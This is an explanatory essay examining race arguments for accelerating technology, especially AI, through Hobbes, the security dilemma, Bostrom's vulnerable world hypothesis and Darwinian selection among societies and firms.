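# Competitive-race arguments for accelerating technological development

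## What is a race argument for faster technology?

A race argument is the claim that a state, company or society should develop a technology, or its whole economy, faster than it otherwise would, because a rival will gain a harmful advantage if it does not. People have argued this way about railways, warships, nuclear weapons and, recently, artificial intelligence. The reason to hurry is what the rival will do. For example, a better rifle may be worth having only because the neighbours will have one, while a vaccine is worth having soon whether or not they do.

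Robert Wright (2001) gives an example in *Nonzero*, observing that Russia and Germany had little choice about modernising in the nineteenth century, since a country that stood still invited conquest. Even a Russian minister who disliked factories and railways would have had a reason to build both. Wright adds that if societies no longer face conquest, breakneck technological advance becomes "an offer they can refuse".

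Spelled out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival is advancing the technology, or soon will.
2. Whoever leads gains something large and lasting.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than ours.
4. Going faster raises our chance of leading.
5. The cost of going faster is smaller than the cost of losing.

Therefore we should go faster.

Few people who argue this way state all five premises. President Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", contains only the premise about lasting gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes it as an instance of the American race narrative. Vice President Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." is about how bad the rival's lead would be. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth supplied the premise about cost, holding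 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. Vance's and Hegseth's remarks both appear in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* by Arbel and Tokson (2026), law professors who think the race idea is mistaken.

A country that speeds up improves its chance of winning the race but doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose that leading rather than trailing is worth D, that speeding up raises the chance of leading by Δp, and that the drawbacks of speeding up, including money spent, accidents and skipped precautions, total C. Speeding up is then worthwhile only if Δp × D is greater than C. If an all-out effort raises the chance of leading from 50 to 60 per cent, the expected benefit is only a tenth of D, which must still exceed all of C. If the rival speeds up too, Δp may shrink to almost nothing while both countries still spend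 the money and take the risks. An advocate can reply that D is so large that even a small fraction of it exceeds any plausible C, but this reply fails if C includes some chance of a disaster as large as D.

The premise that speed helps can also be false. Arbel and Tokson argue that in AI the leader's progress often helps its rivals advance. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. The timing fits Arbel and Tokson's argument, though it does not show how far along DeepSeek already was. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, have lasted decades, because those leads rest on factories, capital and know-how that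 nobody can copy from a published paper. Whether speed produces a lead therefore depends on the technology, not on the size of the stakes.

### The argument applied to AI

Four terms recur in the AI version of the argument. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers differ on how capable those humans must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while others use the level of the most competent humans in every field. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines it, in a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter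 standard, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, also Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. California's law SB 53 defines the term more precisely. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law counts a model as "frontier" if its training takes more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and counts anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model as a frontier developer.

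With these terms in hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view they go on to attack. An actor races to AGI, in their sense, when the main thing driving its decisions about frontier AI is the goal of getting there before anyone else. Such an actor will avoid rules or voluntary limits that might slow its own work, and will try to slow its competitors. They find four assumptions behind the advice to behave like this:

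- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The argument depends most on the assumption that AGI would give the leading country a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that AGI would automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and invention. A country far ahead in both could turn its lead into military superiority. Each of these three steps could fail independently.

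Compared with the general form, the list adds the claim that the technology is feasible and omits the claims that speed helps and that it is worth the sacrifices. Nobody had to argue that railways were possible once trains were running, but AGI racers are asking for sacrifices now for something that may be far off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss further arguments from advocates that bear on whether the sacrifices are worth it. One is that well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delay would also do harm. Another is that slowing AI might slow safety research, since researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the work. Advocates also appeal to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI at a growing pace, but that mostly supports the claims that AGI is near and that its first owner would be far ahead.

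The word "controls" also includes the assumption that the builders of superintelligence can keep it under control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else the "dominance doctrine", and notes that it depends on this assumption. If the builders cannot control what they build, finishing first gives their country no advantage.

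*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the argument differently. It separates the claim that an AI could confer a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment. It also separates the claim that American dominance would be good from the claim that racing is still America's best bet after its rivals have reacted. Debate usually focuses on that last claim more than the others. Mateusz also points out that "best bet" has to mean better than America's other options, not just finishing ahead of China, because a race can leave both countries worse off even as one pulls ahead.

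### Fear, selection and the claim to be better

People who agree that they should race may have quite different reasons for it, and the reasons do not stand or fall together.

One reason is fear. The argument, which can be called Hobbesian after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, is that no common power protects anyone, so each party must arm or advance before the others do. Wright's Russia is an example. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption, similarly finds that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

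The Darwinian argument is based on selection, in which societies or firms that do not adopt stronger technology lose their place to those that do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) has the standard illustration, a clothing company that insists on manual looms and loses its market to companies with industrial ones. The argument does not depend on fear or an enemy, since the owners of the industrial looms need not wish the old firm harm or even know that it exists.

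Another race argument is the moral claim that we would use the technology better than our rivals would. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. On a smaller scale, Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* allows that, if someone worked out how to make powerful AI safe, it would be good for companies that care about safety to build it before those that don't.

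In practice, race arguments combine different grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to spread the race view, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". "Survival" appeals to fear and "free world" to morality, and a reader who accepts one appeal may not notice the other.

Race arguments can rest on fear, self-interest or a moral claim, and different facts would answer these arguments. Each side may reasonably fear the other's lead, and might be reassured if it could check what the other was doing. A firm acting from self-interest, like the weaving firm, gains nothing from learning that its competitor is friendly. It needs a rule that also holds the competitor back, or a better loom. Both sides can believe that the world would be better off with them in front, but they cannot both be right. This moral claim is also the hardest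 to establish, because it requires that victory be much better for the world, whereas self-interest requires only that it be better for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the self-interested version for that reason, and think that their objections also defeat the moral one.

### Is there a finish line?

A race ordinarily has an end point. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* points out that the Space Race ended because it had a clear objective, landing people on the Moon, whereas the objective of an "AI race" is unclear. Most competition over technology has no such end point. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race and grew rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. With stealth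 bombers, countries differed only in degree, since America's rivals had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy.

Whether a competition has a finish line determines how much a competitor loses by coming second. If there is one, arriving a day late may be as bad as never arriving, and almost any sacrifice for speed can look reasonable. In open-ended competition, a laggard loses some sales or bargaining power and can catch up later, so a few months' delay for testing does modest harm, which a government can weigh as it would any other tradeoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this distinction in their definition of a race. They remark that there is "no GDP race", and they count AI as a race only because a decisive strategic advantage would end the contest.

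AGI is a poor choice of finish line for the race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China United States and AI race* asks how anyone would know that a series of ever better models had reached AGI, and what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps six months. A system as capable as a well-educated adult might count as AGI and still leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, prefer to state the argument in terms of superintelligence for a similar reason. A country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another country built it first. They argue that even superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power too suddenly for rivals to keep pace and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

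Whether such a leap is likely depends largely on how AI grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year: roughly 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, rounded down. A follower on the same curve but six months behind would have about a third of the leader's effective compute (1/√10), and would still have about a third ten years later. Compute is not the same as capability, but nothing in this pattern suggests a point at which the race is won. However, if AI systems speed up AI research enough, the growth rate may rise as the systems improve. Under this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, the ratio between the leader and a follower six months behind keeps widening, so a small head start can become a commanding lead.

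Genewein and colleagues add that growth in finite systems usually slows well before it becomes explosive, and that nobody yet knows when automated AI research would begin to slow. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. Present evidence leaves it possible, but uncertain, that the leader would gain an advantage rivals couldn't close, and a race argument that depends on such an advantage should discount the value of winning accordingly.

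Astral Codex Ten complains that many people treat AI as just another technology when someone raises safety, but as a winner-take-all race when someone proposes delay. The complaint seems fair, because the runaway growth that would make AI a winner-take-all race would also leave builders the least time to find out whether they could control what they were building.

Other writers also describe a race, but with a different goal. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts the sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to put AI to use across their economies. Competition of this kind may well be a reason to speed up adoption, but it is a weak reason to speed up development of the next frontier model.

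### Will compete, ought to compete

The prediction "They are going to build it anyway" supports the advice "So we should build it first" only if the other premises also hold. This is easy to miss because people who are visibly racing look like proof that racing is worthwhile. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) gives the example of chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, Grace argues, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that doing so is in their interest, even their selfish interest. The title makes the same point, since other cities bringing in wooden horses is no reason for yours to want the biggest one before you know what is inside.

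The Darwinian argument is especially prone to this mistake because it sounds like a law of nature. Suppose companies that hand more work to AI will displace those that don't. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* accepts that prediction, treats it as a danger, and calls for steps to weaken the selection pressure. A company director might accept the same prediction and buy more AI. The paper and the director agree about what will happen if nobody intervenes, but disagree about whether anyone can intervene and what they would have to give up to do so.

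A government that races because it believes its rival is bound to race may also help make that true, since the rival's plans depend partly on what it sees the government doing. Grace worries that people who treat the other side's commitment as fixed will stop trying to change it, and will accept great harm to third parties because of an incentive that nobody has checked.

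## Does Hobbes's state of nature give a reason to race?

Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and wanted to show why almost any government is better than none, so he described life in a *state of nature*, a condition in which no authority exists to enforce agreements. He wrote mostly about people rather than countries and said little about technology, but his description became the model for race arguments from fear because it explains how people who want only to be safe can end up attacking one another.

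### Why moderate people attack

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because their abilities are roughly equal, people have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two people want something they cannot share, they become enemies.

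Suppose someone plants a field and builds a house. Others may well band together to take the farm, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty. Whoever takes it faces the same danger from others, so everyone has reason to distrust everyone else. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or mastering as many other people as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat.

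Hobbes argues that even people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to expand, because some others enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. These conquerors grow stronger with each victory, so someone who only defends will eventually meet an enemy too strong to resist. The argument works even if there are only a few conquerors, especially if nobody can tell in advance who they are.

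Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, meaning distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". The Hobbesian race argument uses only diffidence, but real contests usually involve all three, and a government that wants gain or prestige can easily claim to want safety.

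Scholars still disagree about what goes wrong in the state of nature. *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three possibilities: people may be shortsighted, they may be rational but stuck in a situation where what is sensible for each is bad for all, or pride and envy may override their calmer judgement. Which explanation is right affects whether it makes sense to race. If rational people are stuck, a rival's good intentions will not end the contest, but if a few proud people cause most of the trouble, it helps a great deal to know who leads the other side.

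Part of chapter 13 fits poorly with an argument for faster development. Hobbes defines war to include the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, just as he takes bad weather to mean more than a shower or two. He writes that during such a period "there is no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". There is also no navigation, large building or geography. A farmer who expects raiders before the harvest does not plant. Although danger gives people a reason to seek power over one another, it also removes their incentive to make the slow investments on which most technology depends.

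Hobbes describes one case in which danger and industry go together. Kings face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Yet "they uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so the misery of the state of nature does not follow. The king's guns protect farms from foreign armies, and his courts protect them from other subjects. Rival states can compete to build better machines only because each has peace at home. Hobbes claims that armed rulers protect industry, but not that their rivalry makes industry grow faster.

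### From people to states

Three centuries later, John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described a similar trap for any groups that live side by side with no higher authority. Each group seeks power to be safe from the power of others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and since nobody ever feels entirely secure, the process continues. Herz called this the *security dilemma*. It can arise from uncertainty alone, even if nobody enjoys conquest.

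The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in detail in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), using the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Germany therefore had reason to worry, whatever Britain intended.

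Jervis also quotes an almost pure race argument from a British army memorandum of 1903. Its author was considering whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. A railway built by Britain alone would give it a defensive advantage, while one built by Russia alone would give Russia an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The author concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, the author never mentions the possibility that neither country would build.

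Given how easily such reasoning spreads, Jervis asks why we are not all dead. Part of the answer is that states are harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. When Americans argued about whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Both camps could accept that no world government would protect the United States. They disagreed about how much damage coming second would do, which can't be determined from Hobbes's theory.

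Jervis names two further conditions that determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to protect one's own. Suppose £50 million of fortifications offsets £100 million of siege guns. If a rival spends an extra £100 million on guns, we can restore our safety for £50 million. Even if the rival treats that as a new threat, it can answer with £25 million, and the whole exchange never costs more than £200 million. But if it takes £120 million to offset each £100 million, successive responses cost £120 million, £144 million and £173 million, and keep growing.

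The other condition is whether arms for attack can be told apart from arms for defence. Jervis's best example is the missile submarine. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so each new one is a threat. Submarine missiles cannot easily destroy other submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond. Jervis admits that this works only if governments believe that being able to retaliate is enough and that having more missiles than the rival brings no extra influence.

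Together the two conditions give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may strike first. Arms races are likely. | The security dilemma exists but is milder. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression is possible. Offensive arms give warning of it. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

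Jervis argues that European leaders before the First World War behaved as if they were in the top left box, because they remembered Bismarck's quick victories, expected the next war to be short and saw little difference between arming to attack and arming to defend. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks leaders who understood this could have been in the bottom right box. Governments act on the danger they perceive, so a mistaken belief about technology can start a race even when the technology gives no reason for one.

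Technologies with many uses tend to belong in the top row. A railway to Seistan could carry grain, reinforcements or an invading army, and a larger economy can fund both civilian and military projects. A rival therefore learns little about a state's intentions from watching it invest. The danger this creates depends on whether the technology favours attack, and an advocate of racing has to show that it does, not just point out that there is no world police force.

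Later writers have complicated Jervis's scheme. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a strong defensive advantage can make it harder for a peaceful state to prove that it is peaceful. Every state, even a greedy one, then has reason to buy defensive arms, so buying them doesn't show that a state is peaceful, and only a large concession would convince others. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a mathematical model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States in the model do best when defence is much stronger, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. Both results count against the rule that a stronger defence always makes cooperation easier, but neither supports arming faster.

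Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) offers another link between Hobbes and racing. Waltz argued that states competing under anarchy come to resemble each other because each copies the military methods of the most successful. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major powers of continental Europe, and Japan, copied the Prussian military staff system. Britain and the United States did not because, Waltz argued, they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

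Waltz's claim is a good reason not to fall far behind, but a weaker reason to try to be first. A state that copies a proven method avoids the leader's failed experiments. France, for example, benefited from the Prussian staff system without having to invent it. Copying protects a state only if it has time to copy, so the case for leading depends again on how quickly a lead could become decisive. The British and American exceptions also show that exposure to attack varies, so states under the same anarchy can have quite different reasons to hurry.

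### What Hobbes advises

Hobbes thought people should leave the state of nature, and that no one could win it. In chapter 14 he writes that while everyone keeps a right to everything, nobody can be secure, "how strong or wise soever he be". This follows from his starting premise that people are roughly equal. Anticipation may be a frightened person's best option, but a large enough alliance can always bring down the strongest person.

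Hobbes's argument is hard to use in support of the claim that the winner of a race will gain something large and lasting. He assumes that rivals are equal enough to remain a danger to each other, which means that no lead is safe. A rival who could gain a permanent lead would not be an equal in his sense. An advocate of racing can reply that a new technology would break this equality, as no sword or conspiracy could. That might be true, but the advocate would have to show it from facts about the technology.

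Hobbes gives his practical advice as "laws of nature", rules for staying alive that reason discovers. The most basic is to seek peace as long as there is hope of getting it, and to use "all helps and advantages of war" when there is not. From this he derives a second law: each person should be willing, when others are too, to give up the right to everything, and to keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Arming is the fallback when this fails. The Seistan memorandum goes straight to that fallback and leaves out the option that neither side builds, which both sides should look for under the second law.

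Hobbes does not support stopping alone. He says that a person who gives up his rights when others will not exposes himself "to prey", which nobody has a duty to do. Even a promise from the other side may not help. In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement in which neither party acts at once and each trusts the other to act later. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger without some power that people fear. A racer can fairly use this argument against someone who wants to stop unconditionally, but it has less force against someone who offers to stop if the rival does and asks how each could check on the other.

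Hobbes also limits the excuse. The suspicion must come from something that happened after the agreement, such as a new sign that the other party will not perform. A fear that did not prevent someone from promising cannot excuse them from keeping the promise. A weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. By this standard, a government that signs a treaty with a rival it already distrusts cannot later cite the same distrust as its reason for breaking it.

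Some agreements can therefore hold even without a common power. A prisoner whose captor releases him in return for a promised ransom has to pay it, since the captor has already done his part. People who swap goods for ready money need hardly any trust. Agreements are weakest when both parties promise to act later. Rivals who could not rely on a ten-year promise to disarm might still exchange small steps that each can see the other take. Hobbes does not suggest this, but it fits his distinctions.

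### A common power over states

The natural reply is that Hobbes could recommend peace to individuals because they can set up a government, whereas states have no higher authority to appeal to. This is true of international politics, and Hobbes would have agreed. If the condition of states is as bad as the state of nature among individuals, his reasoning suggests that they need a common power too. But his remark about gladiators implies that their condition is tolerable, in which case they are not in the emergency that made anticipation reasonable.

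An advocate of racing can answer that the state of nature between states is tolerable only because they stay armed. Hobbes gives this some support, since he says that kings uphold industry by means of their forts and guns. But this justifies maintaining a defence that works, and an argument for racing also needs the premise that the present balance is about to fail.

Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, argues that the system of states may be a late stage of the state of nature. He suggests that Hobbes's famous list of what the state of nature lacks is partly rhetoric. Hobbes also says that families and alliances exist there and that some agreements are valid. If the state of nature was milder than its reputation, the relative calm between states does not prove that they have left it.

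The political philosopher Charles Beitz objected that states are too unlike individuals for the comparison to work, partly because strong states are less vulnerable than people. Sætra replies that nuclear weapons can suddenly destroy an entire state, and that the leaders who make decisions are individuals who can be assassinated. This reply is persuasive for nuclear powers facing one another, but less so for a small state without nuclear weapons, which can do little to a great power even in alliance with its neighbours.

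Sætra's main argument does not depend on the comparison, however. For Hobbes, governments matter only because they keep individuals safe. Nothing in his theory implies that governments should be the size of nation states, and if a world government would keep people safer, they have reason to want one. Sætra points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to climate change as dangers that separate states have failed to deal with.

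Governments could agree to create a world state, but no common power would exist yet to enforce the agreement, and the first government to disarm would take the risk that Hobbes described. Sætra thinks such an agreement is highly unlikely in the short term. He reports Immanuel Kant's view that a world state would be too large to govern effectively, and notes that one built on Hobbes's principles might be neither liberal nor democratic. Kant preferred a federation of republics, which would have no power to force its members to obey.

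Conquest is the remaining route, and Hobbes could seem to support racing for it. He held that a government imposed by a conqueror is as legitimate as one that people set up by agreement. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull observed that Hobbes's theory gives no good reason to resist a world government merely because it was imposed by force. Someone might therefore argue that a country should race for a decisive strategic advantage, rule everyone and end the state of nature for good. But every rival could reason the same way, and each would have grounds to strike before another country finished. Sætra warns that conquest in a world of nuclear and biological weapons would probably increase the danger it was supposed to remove. On Hobbes's account, even a successful conqueror could claim obedience only while it kept the conquered safe.

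Nick Bostrom gives the most developed modern version of the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He says that humanity lives in a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are involved. People's motives vary widely, with many acting mainly from self-interest and a few willing to cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

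Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial or mixed ones, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the semi-anarchic condition. One kind of black ball would be a weapon that gave great powers the means and a strong incentive to strike first. Another would let a small group destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy.

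Insecurity prevents industry in Hobbes's state of nature, whereas in the world Bostrom describes, industry continues and may itself cause the insecurity. A country that speeds up invention to be safe from its rivals may therefore hasten the discovery of what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom does not assert that such a technology is possible, and he thinks a general halt to invention is neither realistic nor desirable. He would rather slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He also considers much stronger policing and global governance, but acknowledges that a government with such powers could become a tyranny.

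A world state would deal with the rivalry between great powers, but it would not by itself stop a small group from doing harm with easily bought materials. States can avoid a particular arms race without solving every problem on Bostrom's list. They need enough assurance about one technology that none of them has to develop it first, which is far less than Hobbes asked of people when he told them to submit to a sovereign.

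## Does natural selection among societies and firms compel progress?

Assurance can calm a frightened rival, but it does not help a society whose neighbours grow faster. According to the Darwinian argument, societies and firms that refuse a stronger technology shrink or disappear, whatever anyone intends. Some people conclude that competition drives progress and that we should accelerate it. To support that conclusion, they must show that selection acts on societies and firms, and that it favours something worth having.

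### Do states and firms meet the conditions?

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive or reproduce more than others. Genes meet these conditions, and other things might too. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that a process can meet all three and still be only marginally Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate, changes are small, and each individual inherits from only a few parents.

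Firms come fairly close to meeting the conditions for natural selection. Their products differ, a new model usually descends from an old one, and customers decide which lines continue. But firms also borrow freely from competitors. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft survived by copying its competitor, replacing Internet Explorer with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

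States fit less well. Boudry and Friederich count empires and human societies among the marginal cases, because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. An equation that biologists use, named after George Price, helps to show what is missing. Let z be the amount of some trait that a member of the population has, w the number of successors it leaves, and a bar an average. The average trait then changes by

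Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance term measures selection and is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures changes between a member and its own successors, such as learning. Suppose two of ten states have railways, and fifty years later all ten states still exist and have them. The average has risen from 0.2 to 1, but each state left one successor, itself, so the selection term is zero and learning accounts for the whole change. If governments adopted railways because they feared conquest, the pressure came from the security dilemma, and selection was at most a threat.

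Even a serious threat doesn't always produce learning. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. The Qing dynasty lost wars and territory and fell in 1912, but China survived, and later governments industrialised it. Failing to modernise did China great harm, but a large state could evidently go decades without modernising and still avoid the extinction that the Darwinian argument suggests.

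One could instead say that the practice reproduces, rather than the state, so that each new country with railways counts as another copy. Selection is then much easier to find, but it no longer guarantees that the countries adopting the practice will do well. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread rapidly from person to person and then led to the deaths of millions of Germans, including many who believed in it.

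### How farming spread

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the spread of farming as its main historical example. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering. Suppose a valley can feed a hundred foragers or a thousand farmers. Even if each farmer is sicker and weaker than a forager, the farmers can take the next valley when they outgrow their own. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or became farmers, until nearly everyone lived by farming.

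Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it. A single band might sensibly have started planting once its neighbours did, but no one could have arranged for all the bands to refuse. Assadi considers competition over land a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence, but not a settled one.

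If that interpretation is right, farming strongly supports the claim that societies may have to adopt what their neighbours adopt, but gives little support to the claim that doing so will make them better off. Selection favoured the way of life that fed more people from the same land, and health mattered only insofar as it affected population size. Farming did eventually make cities, writing and modern medicine possible, but thousands of years too late to help the foragers who lost their land.

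Distance protected some people. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, islanders in the Indian Ocean, could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

### The Victorian version and its critics

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, thought that war had helped to build civilisation by joining small tribes into large nations. But he believed that war had already served this purpose, and that "militant" societies, organised by command, would give way to "industrial" ones, organised by contract. Further improvement would then come from peaceful competition. Spencer opposed state relief for the poor because he thought it shielded people from the consequences of their conduct. He also opposed colonial conquest and military build-ups, so his views offer little support for trying to outbuild a neighbour's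 navy.

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, applied selection to nations more directly in *Physics and Politics* (1872). He held that the strongest nations tend to prevail, and that "in certain marked peculiarities the strongest tend to be the best". He argued that in early history, groups with strict customs defeated looser ones in war because their members were more obedient and disciplined, but that the same customs then kept most nations from changing. Bagehot thought that progress was rare, and that the few nations that kept improving did so because they had learned to govern by discussion.

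The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie defended competition between firms in his essay "Wealth" (1889). Competition might be hard on the individual, he wrote, but it was "best for the race, because it insures the survival of the fittest". By "race" he meant humanity. His main evidence was cheap goods, which let the poor enjoy things that the rich of earlier times could not afford. Carnegie accepted that a few people would end up with most of the money, but argued that they should give it away for the public good during their lifetimes. He also praised heavy taxes on large estates.

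Carnegie's case has some merit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "non-coercive" competition as a major force for human progress, since it drives down costs and, in science, favours true or useful ideas. The qualifier "non-coercive" matters because a railway company could refuse to buy Carnegie's rails if they were bad, whereas foragers could not refuse to have farmers as neighbours. Success in a market therefore depends at least partly on what people want, while conquest can succeed regardless of what people want.

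Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's best-known defender, argued against equating "fittest" with "best" in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, Huxley said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that moral progress requires people to resist natural selection rather than imitate it. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared society to a garden, where the gardener keeps plants for their use or beauty and holds off the weeds that would otherwise replace them.

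An advocate of racing can accept all of this and reply that a society busy with its garden may lose to one that puts everything into weapons. Huxley's argument does not show how the first society can survive. It does show that winning would not make the second society better, which rules out the popular inference that a technology must be good because those who use it win.

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, travelled in Siberia expecting to find fierce competition among animals of the same species, but mostly found them helping one another against cold and hunger. In *Mutual Aid* (1902) he argued that sociable species do best, and he found the same pattern in village communities and medieval guilds. This is a good argument against the view that individuals must fight one another if society is to improve, but a weaker one against Bagehot, whose disciplined tribes cooperated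 in order to beat other tribes.

### Slow selection in a fast world

Selection over a few thousand years may look irresistible even if people have plenty of choice in any one decade. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that two groups of scholars can both be right because they work at different scales. Those who study a single invention closely tend to find that users, firms and politicians could have shaped it differently, while those who study whole civilisations tend to find that societies move along similar paths. His explanation for the larger pattern, which he calls *military–economic adaptationism*, is that economic and military competition constrain how societies and their technologies develop, because arrangements that compete poorly tend not to last.

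This theory supports a race argument only over the timescale on which it holds. A country could go without a useful weapon for fifty years without harm, even if every country that survives for five hundred years eventually has it. A government deciding how fast to move this year therefore needs to know how soon the pressure will arrive.

Differences in growth rate alone are slow to replace one group with another. If two groups begin equal in size and one grows 1 per cent faster per generation, the faster group makes up 73 per cent of the total after a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7), and 98 per cent after about four hundred generations. Conquest and bankruptcy are quicker, but they still take time to remove all the societies and firms that have chosen badly.

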